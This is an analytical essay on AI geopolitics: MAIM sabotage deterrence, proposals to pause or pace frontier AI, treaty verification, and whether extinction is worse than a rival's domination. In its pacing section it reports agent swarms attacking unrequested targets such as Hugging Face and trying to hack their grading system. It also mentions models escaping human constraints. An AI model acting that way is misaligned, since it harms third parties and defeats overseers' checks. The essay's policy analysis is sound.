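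Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to 95 per cent. Developers who discover interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game may behave differently from governments.

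Mazarr goes further and says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, who stress how few and how large the most advanced facilities are, seem to be thinking of disabling one project for a while, which is much easier than disabling a whole industry. That may be enough to stop a recursion already under way, but not to stop a determined country from trying again somewhere else.

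Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that will not give up. If states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. It also has to spend money on protection instead of research. And if it ignores every warning, other states learn something about its intentions before it is too late. These are real benefits, but they only slow a race down, and a government that has lost six months to sabotage may try to make up the time by cutting safety work.

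A state must also dare to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of a successful vague threat, the American nuclear threat against cyberattacks on infrastructure, further weakens their case. If that threat works, it may also deter cyberattacks on important AI data centres. China could still try sabotage too minor or too well hidden to provoke a nuclear response, but such sabotage is the least likely to stop a project.

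It is also unclear whether the United States should go along with MAIM while it is ahead. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the country protects and hides its AI projects and commits to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky, but say it keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory and is not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. They also expect that many Americans would see a deal made under threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail.

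Many people also regard training AI as normal business and would see a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. When Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the description fits the bid for dominance better, and that stopping it is self-defence. That is plausible if the project is a bid for dominance, but a country whose cloud computing service has just been destroyed will not see the attack as self-defence.

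### Does the threat make war more likely?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", creating a hair-trigger balance of terror. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from superintelligence itself. In their view, rational states will escalate against a rival's project whether or not they know of MAIM, and talks, inspections and a gradual escalation ladder can only make this safer.

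The case for MAIM depends heavily on whether Hendrycks and Khoja are right about what states would do without it. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study of three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash found that the absolute probability of war was low. This does not directly contradict Hendrycks and Khoja, since most of the steps on their escalation ladder fall short of war. But if war is already unlikely, MAIM has less to prevent, and a policy of open threats could easily add more risk than it removes.

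Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level general AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM assumes roughly the reverse, that the countries behind will restrain the leader. If the leader is more likely to attack, sabotage could help establish the dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

They name four things that a state considering a preventive attack would weigh: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that human-level AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more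 likely to attack.

The difficulty is acute for MAIM because its threats are credible only if leaders hold those beliefs. Delaney says supporters of MAIM might want to raise China's concern about a race to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. If so, a campaign to promote MAIM might persuade Chinese leaders that they face an emergency and give them a new reason to attack. It might also persuade them to negotiate, and nobody knows which is more likely.

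MAIM's supporters and its critics at RAND also give opposite advice about data centres. RAND's Burdette and Demelash want the United States to spread them out, strengthen them and build spares, so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see this as a drastic escalation. The Cold War offers some support for each view. Submarines made both superpowers safer because they protected each side's ability to retaliate. Fortifying an AI project, by contrast, protects what the rival fears, so the rival may prefer to attack before the work is finished. But if the rival doesn't expect the project to bring dominance, fortifying it mostly makes an attack less tempting.

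The main alternatives from RAND in 2026 favour protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting its progress. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents.

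Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gets the chance to dominate the rest. He concedes that a single sharp threshold could change this. A fast recursion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would be such a threshold, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the leading AI companies are planning for one.

Mazarr's plan also does more to stop one country from dominating others than to stop humans from losing control of AI. He calls for a broad effort to keep AI under control, but a country can direct such an effort only at home. If a rival is careless, a country that has promised not to interfere has no way to stop a project that threatens everyone, and the rival's well-protected data centres would be harder to shut down.

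## The case for pausing, alone or together

People who favour a pause want nobody to build superintelligence until it is safer to do so. They disagree about who should stop, for how long, and whether development should stop or only slow down. Critics often respond to one proposal with an objection to another.

### Four proposals

| Proposal | What happens | When development resumes | Nuclear counterpart |
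|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping alone | One state or company stops, whatever its rivals do | When it chooses | Unilateral disarmament |
| Stopping if others stop | Each stops on condition that the rest do | When the danger has passed or someone breaks off | Mutual disarmament, without a treaty |
| Treaty ban | States forbid superintelligence and inspect one another | When developers can show that it is safe | Mutual disarmament, by treaty |
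| Pacing | Development continues under a speed limit | It never stops | Arms control |

Pausing AI is only loosely comparable to nuclear disarmament, because disarming means destroying existing weapons, while a pause leaves today's AI in use and only delays its successors. In that respect, even a treaty ban is more like the nuclear freeze that American peace campaigners demanded in the early 1980s, under which both superpowers would have kept their weapons but stopped testing, building and deploying new ones. A state can also reverse a pause more quickly than it can rebuild dismantled missiles, because it still has its chips and researchers.

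### Who wants to stop alone?

The objection that a pause would hand victory to China applies mainly to pausing alone, but critics use it much more widely. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) raised it against Amodei, who wants to slow down while keeping America's lead.

Nobody seems to have counted how many pause advocates want a country to pause alone. The best-known statements do not ask for this. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause that included "all key actors". The institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition without saying who should go first, so AEI could attack it as a unilateral moratorium. That criticism better fits a ban passed by Congress, which on its own would bind American developers but not Chinese ones.

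Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, gives the clearest defence of stopping first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

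Whether this gamble is worthwhile depends partly on the chance of an agreement and on how bad extinction is compared with domination, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an opening pause has a 20 per cent chance of leading to an agreement, which would cut the risk of extinction from 30 per cent to 5. The pause then lowers the overall risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that if the talks fail, the lost time raises the chance of Chinese domination by 4 points. Since the talks fail 80 per cent of the time, the pause raises the overall chance of domination by about 3 points. The gamble is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks extinction is at least as bad as domination. If the chance of an agreement is only 5 per cent, the pause lowers the risk of extinction by about 1.3 points and raises the chance of domination by 3.8, so it is worthwhile only if extinction is at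 least three times as bad.

People who are nearly certain that superintelligence would escape anyone's control have less reason to fear that a rival would dominate them if they paused alone, because the rival would lose control of its own AI. But they also expect pausing alone to do little good, since the rival's AI would kill them too. This is why the people most afraid of extinction tend to want a treaty.

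### Stopping if others stop

The 2023 letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Roussel and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that competition was pushing companies to cut corners on safety. They wanted companies to develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", as quoted by Longterm Wiki.

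None of the leading laboratories paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced an AI company of his own four months later.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reply to anyone who wanted the pause only for laboratory research, but governments need time too, and inspection schemes would probably be further along if officials had started on them in 2023.

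A fixed six months also had no connection to what the models could do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the same period, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause as well. All would resume once adequate safeguards were in place. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme works only if the tests detect the danger and companies are willing to report it to their competitors. Competition law may also be an obstacle. Amodei, who wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

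Laboratories began to ask for something like this in 2026. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes Anthropic as the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic also disclosed at the time that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code.

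A company that offers to stop if everyone else does takes very little risk while the others refuse. The offer is still useful, because a hesitant competitor then knows it would not be stopping alone.

### A ban until safety is shown

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 replaced the six months with a condition: scientific consensus on safety, backed by strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. Roussel and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, report that 64 per cent of Americans in its polling opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in support. Those respondents might think differently if they believed China would go ahead.

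Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) make the strongest case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train an AI until it performs well rather than programming its goals, so the goals it ends up with may only resemble the intended ones. People can correct the mistakes this causes in a weak system, but a superintelligence could prevent correction, and would probably destroy humanity while using the world's resources for something else. Developers would therefore have to get the goals right on the first attempt, with methods that do not work reliably even on weaker systems. If this is correct, it does not matter which country builds superintelligence, and the only useful policy is one that stops every country from building it.

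A reader can accept much of this argument without accepting the certainty in the title. If the chance of losing control were 20 per cent rather than close to 100, a verified ban would still remove most of a very large risk. The high estimate matters more when a ban has serious drawbacks or is likely to break down.

Both men belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an agreement to put such a ban into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power used to train any AI system at 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. Members would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement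 harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

Amodei rejects all this, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage from his second essay that Lifland quotes. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is a strong argument against stopping alone but a weak one against a treaty that also binds China, unless the treaty fails. He and his critics differ mainly over the third. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

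Requiring a broad scientific consensus before lifting a ban is also a problem. Scientists might never reach one, and a determined minority could block it for decades while people died of diseases that AI might have cured. Supporters can answer that if experts still disagree after twenty years about whether a machine would kill everyone, that is a good reason not to switch it on. But that answer works only if the disagreement is about evidence, and by then many people would have careers and political loyalties tied to one side.

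### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the following day, more than 1,200 had signed it, including some senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In the full text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz includes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and that the world has no means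 of slowing everyone together.

Much of this request's appeal comes from its modesty. Inspection methods take years to develop, so someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary today can still want the means to carry one out later.

Amodei, whose plan goes further, gave two reasons in September for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Today's models, unlike those of 2023, are worth studying for what can go wrong, and he thought even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

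He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others to do the same.

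At the end of November, Amodei proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

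Pacing resembles the arms control of the 1970s, when the superpowers limited their missile launchers without abolishing them. It might not gain much time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from a single model of AI progress, but even allowing for a large error, a 60-day wait would gain much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

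A waiting period also gives testers a chance to find out whether a model is deceptive before it helps design its successor. Two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious fault, but a subtle one could take much longer.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first read Amodei as proposing to slow to 50, but revised that to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure. He thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. The analogy works well for humanity as a whole but less well for one company, which can stop and still be destroyed by a competitor's mistake.

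Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then have to resume in a worse position. But he says nobody has worked out how pacing would operate, so its supporters can claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company does have a commercial reason to hold everyone at the present speed. That is a reason to have governments and outside evaluators set the limits, and Amodei asks for both.

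### Would a rival cheat?

If a state keeps an agreement to pause while its rival secretly breaks it, it is in the same position as if it had paused alone. The most advanced AI still needs large data centres, so under proposed treaties inspectors would track chips from the factory and check what they are used for.

The inspectors would not have to be perfect. Suppose a cheating state needs twelve months of secret work to get dangerously far ahead, and inspectors and spies have a 15 per cent chance of finding the project each month. The project then has a 14 per cent chance of staying hidden for the whole year. Now suppose better methods let the state finish in three months with a smaller project, and the monthly chance of finding it falls to 5 per cent. The chance that it stays hidden until it is finished rises to 86 per cent.

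Nobody knows exactly when this would happen. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their agreement would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but warned that new methods of building AI could weaken it. The agreement in Gan's model lasts less than three years even with cheaper monitoring, so if Lifland is right that safety research needs many years, it would end before the research was finished.

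How well limits on chips work during a pause depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every eight months. After four years the system needs about 1,600 chips, and after eight years about 24, which would fit in an ordinary office. If governments slowed the halving to once every two years, the system would still need more than 6,000 chips after eight years. This is why the institute's draft restricts research as well as hardware.

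Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, since a few people with a good idea leave little trace. Governments would have to rely on spies, informants and interviews with scientists. Today's AI models make the problem worse, because they could help a small secret team do the work of a larger one. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

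A waiting period is the least demanding of the proposals for mutual restraint, but it may be among the hardest to check from abroad. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show whether a company is using its newest model for research or has set it aside for 60 days. Amodei therefore treats evaluators inside the companies as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. American companies might accept them, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States admitting a rival's evaluators to its most secret projects on the same terms.

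### Small steps that invite a reply

Rivals who do not trust each other enough to sign a treaty can start with unilateral initiatives, limited steps that one state takes first in the hope that its rival will do something similar. In the mid-1960s the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, distinguished these from unilateral disarmament and listed several conditions for them. The state explains its plans clearly to the rival and announces them in advance, if possible in the rival's own country. It does not increase its military spending in the belief that an attack is imminent. The step is never so large that the rival could not match it, and the state does not demand anything in return.

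Horowitz also described unilateral arms limitation, in which a state often announces beforehand what it will do if others take advantage of its restraint. Lifland's plan to pause, negotiate and resume if the talks fail is closer to this than to unilateral disarmament. Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to an initiative, because it is small, public and easy for a competitor to copy. But Amodei also wants the law to impose waiting periods on the rest of the industry, which amounts to a demand for reciprocity.

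The nuclear record gives this approach some support. Horowitz credited unilateral pressure with helping to bring about the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the test-ban treaty of 1963. In June of that year President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the treaty followed within two months. An earlier pause, which both superpowers began in 1958 without a treaty, ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing. The Americans learned of it at once because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is very hard to hide, but other states might not notice if one secretly resumed AI research.

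Horowitz had his own doubts about initiatives, whose advocates assumed that the Soviet Union would be willing and able to follow and that officials under stress would respond rationally to a reasonable gesture. He thought the Cold War came from conflicting national interests as well as fear, and that workers who depended on weapons jobs would resist disarmament. Investors in AI companies have similar reasons to resist a slowdown.

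One possible sign that China would respond to a pause is an essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Critics of a pause often assume that Chinese leaders do not take the danger seriously, and the essay is some evidence against that. But the evidence is weak, because a government that wanted the United States to slow down while it caught up would have good reason to publish the same warning. A better test would be whether China accepted inspectors or limited a project of its own.

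### Where companies and governments stood in December 2026

Most of the industry's leaders had accepted the idea of slowing down, at least in public. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei within a day of his September essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, had dissented two days earlier. But Amodei's specific proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

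Some American legislators wanted more than companies were offering. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The same article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted the government to set safety guardrails for AI. That is a much weaker demand than a pause, and officials could meet it without slowing AI development.

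The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, had not committed to a pause. Parekh said in September that both had declined. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer, but none had become law. That power would let the United States impose a pause on its own companies, but it would still need an agreement with China to avoid pausing alone.

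## How bad a rival's victory would be compared with extinction

A state that gives up racing may lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk that a rival dominates it. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on the severity ratio, which is how many times worse extinction would be than domination by a rival. No one can measure this ratio, but there are reasons to think it is closer to 1,000 and others to think it is closer to 1.

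Even one person's view of how a rival's victory compares with nuclear war can change greatly. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) quotes an article from October 1945 in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell preferred "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. By 1959 Russell thought that no policy could achieve its goals through nuclear war, and he wanted Britain to give up its weapons. His comparison had changed because war had become worse. The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, and Russell later remarked that the early ones were not nearly as bad as their successors. In the AI debate the graver disaster is already extinction, so the argument is mostly about whether domination has become worse too.

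### Red or dead

McMahan thought people usually asked the "red or dead" question too narrowly. It could mean asking whether someone would rather die than live under Soviet rule, or which outcome would be worse for their country. He wanted to know which would be worse for everyone, including people in other countries and people not yet born.

McMahan first considered people already alive. A nuclear war would probably kill most people in the United States and its allies. Most of them would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already under it did, so war would be worse for them. Some might sincerely prefer death, but McMahan argued that they could still choose it under Soviet rule, whereas a war would also kill people who wanted to live. Soviet rule would therefore leave people more choice than war would, which matters to anyone who considers domination worse than death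 because they love liberty.

He thought Soviet domination might be no worse for much of the world than life already was. He asked whether it was better to be a dissident in Poland in the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States supported.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that famines, purges and other atrocities under the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people, and perhaps more than 100 million. Extinction today would kill over 8 billion, about 80 times the higher figure. Counting deaths alone, extinction would therefore be much worse than a rival's victory, even if the rival's rule were as murderous as any in history.

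### People who would never be born

Extinction is much worse relative to a rival's victory if the loss of future generations counts, but it isn't obvious that it does. Concern for future people might seem to be a reason to prevent domination but not extinction, because people born under a tyranny have to live under it, while people who are never born lose nothing.

McMahan answered with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviet Union had conquered the world, people would have had children with different partners or at different times, so different children would have been born. Eventually everyone alive would owe their existence to the conquest. If their lives were worth living, they could not say that it had made them worse off. So the reason to spare distant generations from domination has to be impersonal, meaning that it concerns how good the world is rather than how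 any particular person fares. By that standard, a world with no people seems much worse than one with a bad government, especially since, McMahan added, Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever".

McMahan also argued that bringing people into existence can benefit them. Most of us think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be only misery, because it would harm that person. If so, creating someone with a good life should count as a benefit. McMahan recognized that this argument could not fully explain why extinction is bad. Failing to settle a second planet might deny life to as many people as extinction would, yet extinction seems far worse. He explained the difference by saying that extinction would also end the development of human culture and deprive the living of much of what gives their lives meaning.

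Many people reject the idea that we have a moral reason to create happy people. They can still accept the rest of McMahan's case, including his claim that war would be worse for those already alive, but their severity ratio will be lower.

One objection is that if each of us would risk death to defend our country, we should be willing to risk destruction together. McMahan replied that a soldier who risks her life usually expects her family and country to survive if she dies, and that may be why she is willing. We cannot infer that she would risk everyone's life, or that everyone would agree to let her. An AI researcher may likewise say he would accept a 10 per cent chance of dying for the sake of a free world. He can accept that risk for himself, but his project would also impose it on his neighbours and their children.

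### A regime that never ends

AI could weaken McMahan's argument most where he says that Soviet rule would not last forever. Past dictatorships ended because dictators died, soldiers refused orders, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove nearly all of these threats. Robotic police and soldiers would obey one leader perfectly, and AI with near-perfect lie detection would check every citizen for disloyalty. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

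The philosopher William MacAskill describes how a ruling power might do this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It would first train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, then give it control of the army and police. It would store copies of the AI in several places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As the AIs enforcing the constitution learned and changed, the ruling power would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Rulers might also live indefinitely or copy their minds, as in his example of a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

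Such a regime might not need to rule by fear, because its population could be designed to approve of the dictator. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children as well.

This weakens two of McMahan's arguments. He thought people living under domination could still choose to die, but a government that can watch everyone, or design its subjects' wishes, can take that choice away. The subjects might well find their lives worth living, but that is less reassuring if someone designed them to think so. McMahan also held that the quality of lives matters more than their number, and that below a certain quality no increase in numbers can make up for a further decline. On his own view, then, a regime that kept the quality of all future lives low would cause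 a very great loss.

Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still discover and correct its mistakes. A permanent regime would lose that ability even if its founders meant well. His reason for fearing such a regime therefore does not depend on Western values being the right ones.

Suppose extinction counts as losing the whole value of the future. If a rival's victory has a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanent, and permanent rule would destroy half of that value, the expected loss from the victory is 10 per cent, so extinction is ten times as bad. The table gives this severity ratio for other invented figures. It leaves out the harm done by temporary domination, which is small compared with the loss of the whole future.

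| Chance that the rival's rule is permanent | Share of the future's value lost if it is | Severity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 200 |
| 20% | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 80% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90% | about 1.2 |

Even a fairly small chance that a rival's regime would be permanent matters a great deal. A one in five chance is enough to make extinction only 10 times as bad as the rival's victory. But the two would be equally bad only if the regime were nearly certain to be permanent and its permanence destroyed nearly everything of value. The rival's victory would be worse than extinction only if the regime were worse than having no future at all.

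MacAskill would also lower the ratio by counting extinction as less bad, because he thinks another civilisation may replace ours. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If these successors were as good as we are, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75 per cent less than people usually assume, and a ratio of 8 would fall to 2. An AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation too. But someone who cares about human beings in particular, or doubts that such an AI's civilisation would be worth anything, has no reason to lower the ratio in this way.

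### How likely is permanence?

As rough figures, 80,000 Hours supposes a 10 per cent chance that someone invents an AI system giving a decisive edge, a 3 per cent chance that a totalitarian state gets it first or that the first state to get it becomes totalitarian, and a 1 per cent chance that this state then entrenches its rule forever. Together these give about 1 in 30,000. That product understates how bad domination would be, because the first two figures concern how likely domination is, which belongs elsewhere in the policy table. Only the 1 per cent affects how bad it would be. If permanent totalitarian rule would destroy half the future's value, extinction would be 200 times as bad as domination.

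MacAskill is much more worried. He thinks it reasonably likely that one power or coalition will dominate the world within decades of human-level AI, though it might not be a dictatorship or try to make its values permanent. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he distinguishes our chance of surviving this century from how good the future will be if we survive, and he sees more room to improve the second.

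History seems to be evidence against a permanent dictatorship, since no regime has come close to permanence. A dictatorship with a one in a thousand chance of collapsing or reforming each year would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a less than one in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. MacAskill replies that this annual chance could fall almost to zero once rulers no longer die, no rivals exist and there are no new technologies left to destabilise the regime. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

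That could happen, but the regime would need extraordinary control over its AI. It would have to keep a superintelligence enforcing the same constitution for ten thousand years without the AI misreading it, drifting away from it or replacing the rulers. That is harder than making the AI follow instructions this year. Anyone who doubts that people can control superintelligence at all has even more reason to doubt that a regime could control it for that long.

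Bad rule is also easier to reverse than extinction, at least at first, because people would still be alive to change it. Years might pass between a rival's victory and the point at which its rule became permanent, and in that time leaders could die, factions could quarrel or the public could resist. MacAskill himself points out that the rulers in his central cases could change course but would not.

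### A monopoly at home

Whatever would let a Chinese leader rule forever would also work for an American one. An obedient robot army cannot stage a coup or refuse an illegal order. Rendall and colleagues consider Aschenbrenner's fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, but warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. *Liberty by Design* treats the race with China as existential, but also warns that if Americans automate their military and executive branch without strengthening checks and balances, "we may never be free again". Aschenbrenner himself says it would be hard for anyone to resist "the terrible temptation" to use such power, and puts his hopes in the American constitution.

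The United States has elections and independent courts, while China has one ruling party, which Aschenbrenner condemns for mass surveillance and for interning a million Uyghurs. It is therefore reasonable to think permanent tyranny more likely after a Chinese victory than after an American one. But the benefit of an American victory is only the difference between the two risks. If the chance of permanent tyranny were 50 per cent after a Chinese victory and 20 per cent after an American one, an American victory would reduce the danger by 30 percentage points rather than 50. A mutual pause would avoid both risks for as long as it held.

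### Who bears the risk

A few governments and companies choose between the two dangers, and everyone else bears the consequences. The severity ratio leaves this out because it compares the dangers as if the world were one person choosing between them. Lackey thought that imposing risks on others in this way made nuclear deterrence unjust, whatever the result of a comparison of deaths such as his fifteen-to-one test. By his count, the five nuclear powers had 33 per cent of the world's population in 1985. The rest lived in countries that did not practise deterrence and had never consented to its risks, though a nuclear winter could kill them too.

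His figure is generous to the nuclear powers. China had 1 billion of their 1.6 billion people, while the United States and the Soviet Union, whose rivalry caused most of the danger, together had only about 10 per cent of the world's population. Hardly anyone in China or the Soviet Union had a say in the matter.

Lackey drew on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that imposing a risk is fair when it is reciprocal. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, and each accepts that risk in exchange for being allowed to drive. Countries without nuclear weapons could not endanger the nuclear powers in return, and the nuclear powers were working hard to keep it that way.

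The case against AI developers is similar, and in some ways stronger. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, but a handful of companies make most of the decisions. Most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute opposed the project on present terms. Most countries could not build a comparable system, and American export controls on chips keep some of them from trying. Making the risk reciprocal by giving every country its own project would be a poor remedy, because the risk would be fairer but much larger.

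Lackey doubted that even America's allies believed they benefited from deterrence, though defenders of the nuclear powers could argue that it helped other countries. Britain and France had built their own nuclear forces, and many people in Belgium and the Netherlands opposed the new American missiles. He also dismissed as frivolous the claim that the United States had made the world safer by not starting a preventive war, comparing it to a driver's claim to deserve credit for staying sober.

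The reply is much stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A cure for cancer would help a patient in Nairobi as much as one in San Francisco, and someone who is already dying might gladly accept the risk from AI to get it. But a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good. The patient in Nairobi will also benefit only if the cure reaches her, and she doesn't need any particular country to win the race for that to happen.

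Consent alone cannot settle the question, because a rule requiring everyone's agreement would forbid both racing and pausing. Every policy exposes someone to a risk they did not choose. If the United States paused alone, people in Taiwan and Japan might face Chinese domination without having voted for the pause, and some patients would die waiting for treatments.

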